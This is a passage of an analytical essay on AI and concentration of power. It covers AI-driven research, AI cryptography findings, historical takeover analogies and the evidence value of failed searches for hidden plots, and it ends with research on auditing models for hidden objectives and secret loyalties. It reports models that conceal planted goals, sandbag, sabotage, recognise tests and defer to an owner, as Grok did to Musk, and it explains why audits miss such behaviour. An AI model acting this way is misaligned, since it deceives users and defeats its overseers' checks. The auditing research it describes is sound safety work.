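These comparisons cover only released models. A developer that keeps its best model to itself could be further ahead than any public test shows, and rivals could not train on that model's outputs.

Pistillo and colleagues also collected the companies' figures on how much of their research AI now does. Anthropic estimates, using ratings from its own models, that Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. Claude also writes more than 90 percent of the code that Anthropic adopts. OpenAI's research organisation uses 5.7 workdays of AI agents for every human workday. People still set the broad direction and approve the major decisions, but the companies expect AI to develop its own successors without human help by 2027 or 2028.

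These figures make the feedback loop more believable but don't show how strong it is. If AI did 26 percent of the work instantly and gave no help with the rest, research would go only about a third faster. The leading developers are also automating at about the same time, so faster research would not necessarily put one of them further ahead of the others. According to Pistillo and colleagues, the companies expect an early advantage to compound "into a durable lead in AI itself", though companies competing for investors have an interest in saying so.

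### The cryptography findings of December 2026

Cryptography offers a partial test of whether a small lead in AI gives a few people a power that others lack. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described new attacks on HAWK, a proposed scheme for digital signatures, and on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Anthropic published both attacks because they affected no system in use.

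It treated the next findings very differently. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) announced that each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies had told the US government and agreed with it what to disclose. They withheld the names of the algorithms, their methods and the exact dates of discovery. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the government and the companies had been discussing the subject privately since the summer. The companies had not broken encryption, but they thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

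This comes close to exclusive access, because for months a few companies and government agencies knew about a weakness in systems that other people relied on. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's cyber agency learned of the weakness through classified channels and then confirmed that it was new and valid. Upgrading wouldn't undo all the harm either. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* quotes a warning from the National Security Agency (NSA), America's code-breaking agency, that adversaries already collect encrypted data in the hope of reading it later.

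Other facts count against the idea that one developer could get far ahead. Two companies found weaknesses separately within months of each other, and VandeHei reports that Google had made similar but lesser progress. Such discoveries are much more likely if the leaders are close together than if one is far ahead. Knowledge also spread beyond the discoverers. La Nación's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems* quotes the head of Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, as writing that "we were briefed on something". The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* reports that three US agencies said they expected such AI capabilities to spread widely, including to criminals and foreign adversaries.

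A defence also already existed in the newer "post-quantum" standards, which rest on different mathematics. Britain's cyber agency says they already protect about 70 percent of the country's internet traffic. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish switching their systems in the first half of 2027. An attacker would therefore have about a year before the quickest defenders finished switching, but several years before the slowest did, since Britain's deadline for its most important systems is the end of 2030.

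The episode also shows that a government can still restrain the companies. The NSA asked them to stop this line of research, though the sources disagree about whether they all did. *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (Khaleej Times, 2026) takes their joint statement as a sign that they are still running tests. *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking* (Faisal, 2026) relays a Reuters report that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all paused. VandeHei found it unclear whether all of them did.

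If the companies did stop, that is evidence against Cotra's scenario of a company overpowering a state, at least with the AI of 2026. It is weaker evidence against concentration of power inside the state. According to Faisal, the NSA is considering rules that would require security clearances for this research and give the agency the first look at major findings. Such rules would move exclusive access from several competing companies to one agency, which would reduce the danger from a chief executive but give more power to a president who controlled that agency.

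Even complete success at breaking codes would fall well short of a decisive strategic advantage. A government that could read every message would know its rivals' plans, but it would still need forces to defeat those rivals.

### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from July 1945 until August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested one. The Soviet Union still blockaded West Berlin in June 1948, and the United States responded by flying in food and coal.

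Part of the reason was that the Americans produced few bombs. They had about nine in mid-1946, 13 a year later and around 50 in mid-1948, and each took a team of specialists days to assemble. The United States was far ahead for four years, but in May 1949 a committee of its own officers under General Hubert Harmon concluded that a planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would not by itself force the Soviet Union to surrender.

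The United States also lost its lead sooner than it expected. In July 1949 the Central Intelligence Agency judged mid-1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb. The first Soviet test came less than two months later. Soviet spies, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs, had supplied the design of the American bomb, and the Soviet Union copied it closely.

The American nuclear monopoly is imperfect evidence because the United States never tried to use it to rule the world. A more ruthless government might have threatened to bomb any country that built a reactor. A lead in AI could also widen in a way the American lead could not, because AI might help to design better AI. But it could be easier to lose. The Soviet Union still had to produce plutonium after stealing the bomb's design, whereas a thief who copied a finished AI model would need only enough chips to run it.

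### Cortés and his allies

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with roughly 500 soldiers and took Tenochtitlan, the Aztec capital, two years later. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020), Daniel Kokotajlo argued that conquests like this one show that a modest advantage in technology and experience can be enough to take over a region.

The Spaniards won with the help of local allies. The Aztecs drove them out of Tenochtitlan in June 1520 and killed several hundred of them. Cortés recovered in Tlaxcala, an independent state that had long fought the Aztecs. He returned in 1521 to besiege the city with about 900 Spaniards and an army of local allies that historians estimate at between tens of thousands and 200,000. By then, smallpox brought by the Europeans had killed a large part of the city's population.

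Kokotajlo partly answers the objection about disease with the example of the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque, who captured Goa, Malacca and Hormuz between 1510 and 1515 in a region where Europeans brought no new plague. But these were ports, which his ships could supply and defend, and the Portuguese did not conquer the large states inland.

The Tlaxcalans joined Cortés because they wanted to defeat the Aztecs, and few of them could have foreseen that Spain would eventually rule everyone. This suggests a group leading in AI might not need its own robot army if it could offer one faction a victory over another. It would then depend on that faction, as Cortés depended on Tlaxcala. A coalition against the leader is therefore the most important thing to watch for. If other states or domestic opponents can combine against the leader faster than it can recruit them, it could still lose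 even with a technological advantage much larger than Cortés's.

### Keeping control

Even a group that won might not keep power. The Spanish Crown removed Cortés as governor within a few years, although Spain itself ruled Mexico for three centuries. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022) that advanced AI could make control last far longer, because a regime could store its goals exactly, keep many backup copies, and have AI that never ages and whose goals never change enforce them for millions of years. Davidson adds that a dominant country could use its lead to claim resources in space, where more than 99.9999999 percent of the sun's energy goes, so that no later challenger could catch up. These arguments address the problems of rulers dying and officials drifting from their instructions, but they assume that the AI keeps obeying and that no outside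 rival survives. They also don't explain how a group of 25 would decide who gives the AI its orders, and a dispute over that could end the regime even if every machine worked perfectly.

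## Claims about what cannot easily be seen

On some routes to power, plotters would have to hide what they were doing until nobody could stop them, which makes claims about such plots hard to check. Investigators who find a hidden loyalty in an AI model have evidence of a plot, but if they find nothing, a believer can answer that the plotters hid it well. Someone who gives that answer after every search will never have a reason to abandon the claim, even if it is false.

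### When finding nothing counts

How far an empty search counts against a claim depends on two probabilities. Let d be the probability of finding the evidence if the claim is true, and f the probability of finding it if the claim is false. The likelihood ratio of finding nothing is

(1 − d) ÷ (1 − f)

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a chief executive is secretly building a drone army. Drones need factories and parts, so a thorough check of suppliers and satellite images might find signs of a real army 90 percent of the time. If the check never gives false alarms, finding nothing has a likelihood ratio of 0.1 and lowers the reader's estimate to about 2.4 percent. If the claim were only that the executive has discussed a takeover with three friends, the same check might find signs of that 5 percent of the time, so finding nothing would lower a 20 percent estimate to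 about 19 percent.

Finding nothing supports a claim only when that result is more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. This can happen when plotters remove something that would normally be there. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and wrote to Stalin that they must be working on a bomb. Physicists normally publish on an exciting new subject, so their silence was much more likely if they had a secret project.

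Missing records are weaker evidence of a cover-up when such gaps often have innocent causes. Dentith's *Conspiracy theories on the basis of the evidence* gives the example of the CIA inspector general's office, which deleted its copy of a 6,700-page report on the agency's torture programme and called the deletion a clerical error. Offices do lose files by accident, so a reader would need to know how often this happens before treating the loss as a cover-up.

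If a believer says that the plotters would leave no trace, d is zero and an empty search has a ratio of 1, so it doesn't weaken the claim. But the believer has to hold this view before the search and give it a realistic share of the probability. Suppose a reader starts at 10 percent, with 8 percent for a plot that a search would find nine times in ten and 2 percent for a plot that no search could find. After an empty search, the 8 shrinks to 0.8 and the 2 stays the same, so the total is 2.8 out of 92.8, or about 3 percent. Further searches can't push it below about 2.2 percent, because they can't rule out the undetectable plot.

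### Conspiracy theories and trust

Philosophers have debated such claims under the heading of conspiracy theories. Dentith uses the term neutrally, for any theory that two or more people are working together in secret towards some end. By this definition, the claim that an executive has planted a loyalty in an AI model is a conspiracy theory, and so is the standard account of the September 11 attacks.

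The philosopher Karl Popper objected to explaining social events by finding the people who planned them. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conspiracy Theories*, he accepted that conspiracies happen but thought few succeed, because few things turn out exactly as anyone intended. This is a reasonable objection to the idea that a small group could steer the whole world for centuries, but a poor one to claims of a coup, because the plotters need only a few things to go as planned for a few days.

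In *Of Conspiracy Theories*, Keeley (1999) rejects the common complaint that conspiracy theories are bad because nobody can falsify them. Physicists can insist on falsifiability because atoms don't try to mislead them, but Richard Nixon and his staff tried to mislead the Watergate investigators. An investigator who gave up the first time the evidence pointed away from a conspiracy would have missed a real one.

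Keeley's own test is how much distrust a theory requires as time passes. If a newspaper investigates an alleged plot and finds nothing, the believer has to suppose that its reporters missed the plot or joined it. If a court then clears the suspects, the believer has to explain the judges' decision as well. Eventually the theory requires so much distrust that the believer has no reason left to trust any source, including the ones that first suggested the plot. The perfectly hidden plot in the numerical example should therefore start at 2 percent or less, because it has to deceive or recruit everyone who might look.

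Keeley also thinks that large organisations can't keep explosive secrets, because they contain too many people with too many agendas. This argument would be weaker if AI systems with no agendas of their own did the work. The test of growing distrust would still apply, because reporters, judges and rival companies would still be looking.

Dentith's reply to this kind of general suspicion is that each theory must be judged on its own evidence. A claim that someone planted false evidence is a separate hypothesis and needs its own support. If that claim fails, the conspiracy may still be real, but the believer can no longer use the cover-up to explain away facts that don't fit the theory. Dentith adds that the chance of a cover-up depends on the society, so a reader in a country with a long record of official deceit can reasonably start with a higher estimate.

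Keeley and Dentith disagree less than they seem to. Dentith is right that secrecy alone is not a good reason to dismiss a claim. Keeley's test explains how a claim can start out reasonable and become unreasonable after several good investigations fail to support it.

### How long a secret lasts

Keeley's point about large organisations suggests a calculation. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, supposes that N people know a secret and that each has the same small probability p of giving it away in any year, on purpose or by accident. The chance that all of them stay quiet for a year is (1 − p)^N, so the chance of a leak is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Grimes uses this as the average number of leaks per year, and assumes that leaks occur independently and that one is enough to expose the secret. The probability that it is out after t years is then

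L = 1 − exp(−t(1 − (1 − p)^N))

To estimate p, Grimes took three scandals that insiders had exposed and assumed that each had at least an even chance of coming out by the time it did. The NSA had about 30,000 staff when Edward Snowden revealed its PRISM internet surveillance after roughly six years, which gives a p of about 4 in a million. The Tuskegee study, in which American health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated, gives almost the same figure. A scandal over bad forensic science at the FBI, which involved 500 staff and came out after six years, gives about 245 in a million. Grimes used the lowest value, which favours the conspirators.

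| People who know | p per year | Out after 1 year | After 10 years | After 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 4.09 in a million | 4% | 33% | 87% |
| 10,000 | 245 in a million | 60% | over 99.9% | nearly 100% |
| 10 | 4.09 in a million | 0.004% | 0.04% | 0.2% |
| 10 | 245 in a million | 0.2% | 2.4% | 12% |

Even at the higher leak rate, ten people would probably keep their secret for 50 years. Ross (2022), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, calculates that at the lower rate a group of 100 would take about 7,327 years to reach a 95 percent chance of exposure. He concludes that the argument "someone would have talked" works only against large conspiracies. Keeley had argued that small conspiracies must grow because they need to bring in whoever investigates them, but Ross points out that plotters can mislead investigators without recruiting them.

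The formula holds only if the number of people stays the same. Grimes's original paper also applied it to groups that shrink as members die, and for these groups the probability of exposure rose and then fell, which is impossible because an exposed secret stays exposed. Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, traces this to a basic error in calculus. Grimes (2016), in *Correction*, replaced the multiplication by t with an integral that adds up the changing leak rate over time. His main results didn't change because they had assumed a constant number of people.

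The formula also causes a problem for large groups. Because 1 − (1 − p)^N can never exceed 1, it allows at most one expected leak per unit of time, however many people know, so the answer depends on whether the calculation uses years or weeks. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (Grimes 2021) switched to weeks and found that a plot involving 886,640 drug company staff would reach a 95 percent chance of exposure in 45 weeks. With the same leak rate per person, the yearly version gives about three years. Using N × p as the group's leak rate avoids the problem and gives about 43 weeks. For 10,000 people, the difference is small at the lower leak rate per person. At the higher one, N × p gives about a 91 percent chance of exposure within a year, compared with 60 percent in the table.

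### What the leak rate leaves out

The estimates of p are much less reliable than the algebra. Grimes counted the whole NSA as conspirators, although he acknowledged that far fewer people would have known about PRISM. If only 300 knew, p would be 100 times higher. He also used only secrets that came out, which probably makes his estimate too high. He acknowledged this too, but thought his other assumptions outweighed it.

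Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, argues that more careful counting can't fix these problems. Nobody knows how many secrets have never come out, and the number of people in a position to discover a secret has little to do with the size of the institution. The Tuskegee researchers, for example, published their results in medical journals, so many outside doctors could have worked out what they were doing. Dentith adds that Snowden and the other two whistleblowers were employees who came across the wrongdoing and objected, not conspirators. Hagen accepts most of this but notes that the whistleblowers still worked inside the institutions, so Grimes's focus on insiders has some basis.

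The rate must also depend on what people gain or lose by talking. *Suspicious conspiracy theories* describes a test from the philosopher Charles Pigden, who calls a conspiracy "defectible" if its members would lose little and gain much by leaving. If the paper is right to adopt this test, silence is evidence against a plot only where somebody had a good reason to talk. An engineer who could sell the story and easily find another job is more likely to talk than one whose wealth is in the company's shares.

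A coup doesn't need to stay secret for long. Hagen stresses that many conspiracies need to stay hidden only until they reach their goal. A plot that needed one year and 10,000 people would have a 4 percent chance of exposure at Grimes's lower rate and at least a 60 percent chance at his higher one. That range is too wide to justify either reassurance or alarm.

AI affects this calculation mainly by changing N. If ten people with obedient AI could do work that now takes 10,000, the ten-year chance of a leak at the lower rate would fall from 33 percent to 0.04 percent. The absence of a whistleblower would then offer little reassurance. But this holds only if AI has replaced the other 9,990 people. Someone who alleges a large hidden plot today, while companies still need engineers, suppliers and data-centre staff, has to explain why none of them has talked. The fewer people a claimant says are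 involved, the more the claim depends on AI having replaced the rest.

AI systems may also leave evidence that human helpers wouldn't. A person who helps plan a crime can keep quiet about it, but a company's computers may store the plotters' whole conversation with an AI system, and any engineer with access could copy it. The plotters could delete the records, though a missing log might attract attention.

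### Four secrets

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed about 125,000 people at its peak, most of whom didn't know what they were making. Army investigators dealt with more than 1,500 cases in which project information reached people who shouldn't have had it, yet the American public learned of the bomb only when the government announced the attack on Hiroshima in August 1945. Grimes's assumption that one leak is enough to expose a secret fails here, because a leaked detail about a strange factory in Tennessee meant little to someone who didn't already suspect a bomb.

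The Soviet government did suspect that the United States was building an atomic bomb. Besides Flyorov's letter, it had reports from Klaus Fuchs and other spies. When President Truman hinted at a powerful new weapon in July 1945, Stalin already knew about it. The project was hidden from American voters and most of Congress but not from a foreign rival. The same could easily happen with a secret AI project, since intelligence services search for such projects much harder than the public does.

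Ultra was the intelligence the Allies got by breaking German codes. By 1945 nearly 10,000 people worked on it at Bletchley Park and its outstations in Britain, and thousands of them knew enough to expose it. The British public learned about it in 1974, when F. W. Winterbotham, a former intelligence officer, published a memoir. Grimes's formula gives a secret known to 10,000 people only about a 30 percent chance of surviving the 29 years after the war at his lower leak rate, and almost no chance at the higher one. Ultra is one case, and it is famous because it lasted, but it suggests that committed people can keep a secret far better than the FBI's staff did.

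Ultra left traces during the war. German supply ships sank at remote meeting points, and convoys steered around waiting submarines. The German navy investigated several times and decided that its codes were safe, blaming spies, radar or bad luck. The British encouraged such mistakes by sending a reconnaissance plane over a convoy they already knew about, so that the crews would blame the plane. The Germans had evidence, but it fitted other explanations almost as well. The Soviet Union again knew more, because John Cairncross, who worked at Bletchley Park, was passing it decoded messages.

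The Soviet biological weapons programme broke a treaty the country had signed in 1972. Tens of thousands of people worked in it, many for an organisation called Biopreparat that claimed to make medicines. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the American biologist Matthew Meselson at first found this plausible. When he was able to investigate in Sverdlovsk in the 1990s, his team mapped where the victims had been and found that nearly all of them had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory. Contaminated meat could also have caused anthrax deaths, but only an airborne leak would explain that pattern.

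By then insiders had also talked. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989, about 15 years after the organisation's founding. Grimes's model fits this case better than the other three, although American officials had suspected the truth since the deaths in Sverdlovsk.

From 2006, Volkswagen engineers developed software to hide how much the company's diesel cars polluted. The software recognised an official emissions test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, ran the pollution controls fully during the test, and reduced them on the road. Volkswagen sold about 11 million cars with this software. It is still unclear how many people knew, but American prosecutors found that about 40 employees later destroyed documents. No insider exposed the scheme publicly in its first eight years.

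Researchers at West Virginia University discovered Volkswagen's emissions cheating by accident. They had expected diesels sold in the United States to be clean, and in 2013 they put measuring equipment in the cars and drove them on ordinary roads. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. American regulators investigated, and the company confessed in September 2015.

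Passing an official emissions test was almost no evidence that a Volkswagen was clean (a likelihood ratio close to 1), because a car with cheating software would pass too. Repeating the test would have added little. Road tests changed the conditions that the software used to recognise a test, and the same precaution applies to audits of AI models that may recognise when they are being tested.

### Iraq's missing weapons

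Intelligence analysts made the opposite mistake about Iraq. American agencies reported in October 2002 that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. United Nations inspectors returned the following month, carried out more than 700 inspections at about 400 sites, and found no stockpiles. Donald Rumsfeld, the American defence secretary, had already said that absence of evidence isn't evidence of absence. The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003. The Iraq Survey Group then searched the country, found only old leftover munitions, and concluded that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stockpile in 1991.

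The analysts had good reason to suspect concealment. Iraq had denied for four years that it had biological weapons, then admitted in 1995 that it had made them, so the hypothesis of a cover-up had, in Dentith's terms, evidence of its own. Iraq had also destroyed weapons without keeping proper records, and Saddam Hussein wanted Iran to think he might still have some. This made concealment more likely but not certain, yet analysts used it to dismiss searches that found nothing. A presidential commission found in 2005 that they had tended to attribute missing evidence to Iraqi deception.

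The analysts could instead have counted the failed searches as evidence against the stockpiles. Suppose an analyst was 90 percent sure that the stockpiles existed and thought that, if they did, each site had a half-percent chance of revealing them. The chance of finding nothing at 400 sites would be 0.995 to the power of 400, or about 13 percent. That result would lower the analyst's confidence from 90 percent to about 55 percent. The visits weren't fully independent, since Iraq might have moved the weapons around, so the real drop should have been smaller but still visible in the assessments. Hans Blix, the chief inspector, later said that his teams had followed intelligence tips to many sites and found no banned weapons at any of them. Those were the best searches available, because the tips came from the agencies that were most certain the weapons existed.

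Rumsfeld and others asked the public to trust secret agency reports that it couldn't check. Dentith argues that people should suspend judgement on claims based on secret evidence unless something public supports them. This applies equally to a government that says it has secret proof of a plot at an AI company and to a company that says its own secret tests have ruled one out.

### Whether people will still notice

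In her interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar suggests that AI could weaken a whole society's ability to understand what is happening, which goes further than any claim about a particular secret. Events might move too fast for people to follow. Governments and large companies might have much better AI than everyone else, and the money and data to learn things that nobody else can. They might also use AI to mislead people, for instance by supplying the assistants that others get their news from.

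The interviewer objects that people have always feared misinformation, and cites a study finding that most people still get their news from mainstream sources and are fairly hard to fool. Hadshar accepts that things may turn out fine, and that AI should make it much easier to check facts. But she expects people to need AI to keep up, and she worries more about judges and journalists than about the general public. She also expects outsiders to have trouble finding out who has the best models or the most computing capacity, so business leaders might mistake a permanent loss of power for the usual amount of corruption.

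If she is right, d falls for almost every search, so finding nothing is weaker evidence against a hidden takeover. A takeover becomes harder to rule out, but no more likely to be under way. Her argument does imply that a future plot would be more likely to succeed, which is a different claim. Anyone who cited eroding awareness to explain the lack of evidence for a present plot would be making the mistake that the analysts made about Iraq.

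Researchers could also test the erosion itself by measuring how long outsiders take to learn of important events and whether the delay is growing. Two cases from late 2026 give mixed evidence. Ukrainian drone units noticed the speed limit on their satellite links at once, but weeks later nobody had publicly established who ordered it. The American government and AI companies discussed weaknesses in internet cryptography for months before telling the public. Both delays came from ordinary secrecy, which long predates AI, so they are little evidence for the new part of Hadshar's argument. The cases do suggest that outsiders notice an effect much sooner than they learn who caused it.

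### Naming the traces

Anyone who claims that someone has hidden control should say, before searching, what traces they expect, who could see them, and how likely a search would be to find them if the claim were true. An analyst who decides how well the plotters can hide only after finding nothing can always choose an answer that fits the claim. Likewise, a sceptic who says that somebody would have talked should be able to say how many people would have known and what they stood to gain.

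| What the claimant says is hidden | Traces to expect | Who could look | If they find nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A private drone army | Factories, orders for parts, test flights | Suppliers, customs officers, satellite companies | Strong evidence against |
| A model far stronger than any the company admits to | Computing time and electricity that its known work doesn't explain | Chip suppliers, power companies, regulators | Moderate evidence, since the company could call it routine research |
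| A loyalty planted in a widely used model | Advice that favours one person across many customers | Customers who compare it with other models | Weak evidence if the loyalty is waiting for a signal |
| An agreement among a few people to seize power | Possibly none until they act | Their friends and colleagues | Almost no evidence |

Searching can hardly refute a claim like the one in the last row. Its probability should stay close to what the historical record and those people's opportunities justify. Anyone who wants others to assign it a higher probability needs positive evidence, such as a document, a witness or an order that only a plotter would have given.

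## Testing AI systems for hidden loyalties

A loyalty planted in an AI model is easier to study by experiment than anything else a plotter might hide. Researchers can plant one themselves, give the model to colleagues who don't know what it contains, and measure how often those colleagues find the loyalty. That rate is an estimate of d, the chance that a search succeeds if the claim is true, which for most secrets is only a guess.

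A secret loyalty serves a particular person or organisation, which Kwon and colleagues (2026) call its principal in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*. Ordinary bias has no principal, so a model that learned to dislike a tax from its training text will criticise the tax whoever proposes it. A model loyal to a politician would start praising the tax if the politician switched to supporting it. Openly programmed obedience does have a principal, but it isn't secret. If a company published a rule that its model defers to the chief executive, customers could leave and governments could object. Kwon and colleagues think such pressure might be enough, but it requires people to know about the loyalty.

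An auditor can test for a hidden loyalty by asking the model to assess two identical bids for a contract, changing only the bidder's name, and repeating this with many names. A bias about prices affects both bids equally, so a gap that appears for one name needs another explanation. The explanation may be innocent, since models are trained on much praise and criticism of famous people. In *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, a summary of their paper, Kwon and colleagues therefore recommend that auditors compare each suspected principal with similar figures.

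Loyalties also vary in breadth. A model with a narrow loyalty takes a fixed action when it detects a particular signal, while a model with a broad one looks for chances to help its principal in every conversation and chooses its own methods. Kwon and colleagues report that researchers have built narrow loyalties, but consider it an open question whether current methods can produce broad ones. A narrow loyalty might be enough to make military robots obey an illegal order on a single day. A model that passes its loyalty on to its successors for years, as in Forethought's scenario, probably needs a broad one.

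### Blind searches for planted goals

In an auditing game, one team hides something in a model and other teams look for it without knowing what it is. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues, describes the best-known one. Their model had learned to do whatever it believed would score well with the automated graders used in AI training, even when users wouldn't want it, such as recommending bottled water to someone travelling to Switzerland. It had also learned to keep quiet about this. Three of the four investigating teams could examine the model's internal workings and search its training data, and all three identified the objective. The fourth could only talk to the model and did not identify it.

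Access seems to matter, though four teams are too few to measure how much. Bricken, Wang and colleagues (*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, 2025) gave the same puzzle to AI agents, which can attempt it many times without remembering the answer. A single agent solved it 13 percent of the time, and often fixed on an early guess. Pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42 percent. The most useful aids were a search tool for the training data and interpretability tools, which analyse a model's internal activity. The researchers had also used this puzzle to develop the agents, so the success rates may be too high. When Anthropic rebuilt the model on a freely available one, simple methods of questioning it failed to uncover the objective, but a signal inside the model gave a clue.

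A dishonest company could withhold some of the evidence needed to test its AI system for hidden loyalties. An outside auditor can search the training data only if the company hands it over, and would have trouble telling whether the copy was complete.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models for *AuditBench*, because testing tools on a single model can't show which ones work in general. They planted each of 14 behaviours in four models, varying how they planted it and how they trained the model to deny it. The behaviours ranged from constant flattery to a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. An AI auditor investigated each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. After each investigation, it could make ten guesses at the planted behaviour, and another AI checked whether any of them was right.

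| What the auditor could do besides chat | Behaviour found |
|---|---|
| Nothing more | 35.5% |
| Have the model continue large batches of unfinished text | 58.0% |
| Have it write the user's side of many conversations | 53.2% |
| Begin many of its answers for it | 51.6% |
| Read reports from another automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Adjust its internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

The best tools all got the model to produce text in situations where it might not have learned to hide its planted behaviour. One such behaviour was to give only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers, which resembles a loyalty because it treats one group of people differently. Ordinary questioning rarely exposed it. When the auditor had the model write users' messages, many of the imaginary users claimed to work at Anthropic. The auditor then compared how the model treated different users, and found the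 behaviour in 15 of 16 attempts on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

Interpretability tools helped less in AuditBench than in the Marks game. On the easiest models they raised the average success rate from 40 to 47 percent, but on models with stronger training against confession they lowered it by almost 4 percentage points. Part of the reason may be that the auditor had no training data to search. It also used its tools badly, never trying the basic version of text completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect more capable agents to make better use of such tools.

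The auditor's success depended as much on how hard the models' makers had tried to hide the behaviour as on the choice of tool. Averaged over all the tools, the auditor succeeded 51 percent of the time on the easiest type of model and 22 percent on the hardest. On the hardest type, no tool beat plain conversation by more than about 2 percentage points. In a summary of the work, Sheshadri and colleagues list the pro-Russian loyalty among the behaviours that ordinary questioning often failed to bring out.

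### False alarms

Every model in AuditBench has a hidden behavior to find, so the results can't show how often an auditor would wrongly flag a harmless model. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested for both false alarms and missed detections. Sandbagging means hiding an ability during tests, which a plotter might also want a model to do. One team prepared two sandbagging models and three harmless ones, and gave some of them odd habits, such as switching languages mid-reasoning. The other team spent up to 160 working hours questioning the models and examining their internal activity.

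That team judged only one of the five models correctly. It flagged all three harmless models and one sandbagger, and recommended the other sandbagger as the only model fit for release. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, it judged two correctly. Training a sandbagging model on a single correct answer was enough to bring out its full ability, but this sometimes improved harmless models too, so improvement alone didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging.

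In the first stage, an alarm went off for all three harmless models and one of the two with hidden loyalties. In this sample, an alarm therefore had a likelihood ratio of 0.5, which would make it evidence against a hidden loyalty, but five models are far too few to establish that. An alarm means little until someone has measured how often it goes off for harmless models.

Anthropic's pre-release audit did better on an easier test. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) prepared three models that sabotaged Anthropic's work and two that didn't. An AI agent ran about 2,100 test conversations, and a researcher who didn't know which models were which then correctly identified the saboteurs within two hours. The agent alone flagged only one saboteur. It had recorded clear evidence against the other two in individual conversations, but lost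 it when it averaged the scores and wrote its summary. Treutlein and colleagues stress that nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide. One saboteur mentioned its hidden goal in its written reasoning.

*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) found that auditors without access to a model's internal workings seldom detected narrow secret loyalties, even when they knew whom the model was loyal to.

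### What a clean audit is worth

If an audit method detects 60 percent of models with hidden loyalties and never flags a model without one, a clean audit multiplies the odds of a hidden loyalty by 0.4. A reader who thought the chance of a hidden loyalty was 5 percent should then lower that estimate to about 2 percent. If the method cannot detect hidden loyalties, the reader should stay at 5 percent, however thorough the audit looks.

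| Loyal models caught | A clean audit multiplies the odds by | 5% becomes | 50% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 5% | 50% |
| 22% | 0.78 | 3.9% | 44% |
| 60% | 0.4 | 2.1% | 29% |
| 90% | 0.1 | 0.5% | 9% |
| 98% | 0.02 | 0.1% | 2% |

The 22 percent row uses the average success rate on AuditBench's hardest models. That rate probably overstates how well a real audit would do, because a real auditor doesn't get ten guesses.

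If the same auditors also flagged 20 percent of models with no hidden loyalty, a clean audit would multiply the odds that a model has one by 0.5 instead of 0.4, and a positive audit would multiply them by only 3.

Repeating an audit that found no hidden loyalties adds little evidence if the method always misses the same kinds of loyalty, so a second team should use different tools or get access that the first team lacked.

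The catch rate is also uncertain. Treutlein and colleagues' researcher caught all three saboteurs, but an auditor who catches only 37 percent of saboteurs would do the same about one time in twenty. Auditors would have to catch about 150 secretly loyal models in a row to show with the same confidence that they catch at least 98 percent.

All of this depends on a model behaving the same way during an audit as in ordinary use. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to detect emissions tests and pollute less during them, and some AI models can also tell when they are being tested. Britain's AI Security Institute built a test environment that imitates a coding agent's work inside an AI company, and found that models in it considered whether they were being tested much less often. This should make a finding of no hidden loyalty somewhat more informative, though a model can recognise a test without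 mentioning it.

### Grok and Elon Musk

In July 2025 users found that Grok 4, a chatbot newly released by Elon Musk's AI company xAI, sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering. Simon Willison, a programmer who tests AI systems, describes in his post *Grok* (2025) asking it for a one-word answer on whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. Grok searched for Musk's posts, wrote in its visible reasoning that his stance "could provide context", and answered "Israel". Two other people saw similar searches, but a fourth saw Grok look up its own earlier statements and answer "Palestine". When Willison asked whom "one" should support, Grok ran more general searches and wrote a long comparison of the arguments. AFP's *Latest Grok chatbot turns to Musk for some answers* (2025) reports the same behaviour on a question about colonising Mars.

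Willison searched Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions a company gives its model, for an instruction to consult Musk and found none. He guessed that Grok knew xAI had built it and that Musk owned xAI, and so looked up Musk's views when a user asked for its own opinion. Four days later xAI gave much the same explanation and added a line to the prompt telling Grok to base its answers on independent analysis. According to The Decoder's *Grok 4 is not officially instructed to follow Musk's views* (2025), xAI had already written that the behaviour was not its desired policy and that it was working on a fix to the model itself.

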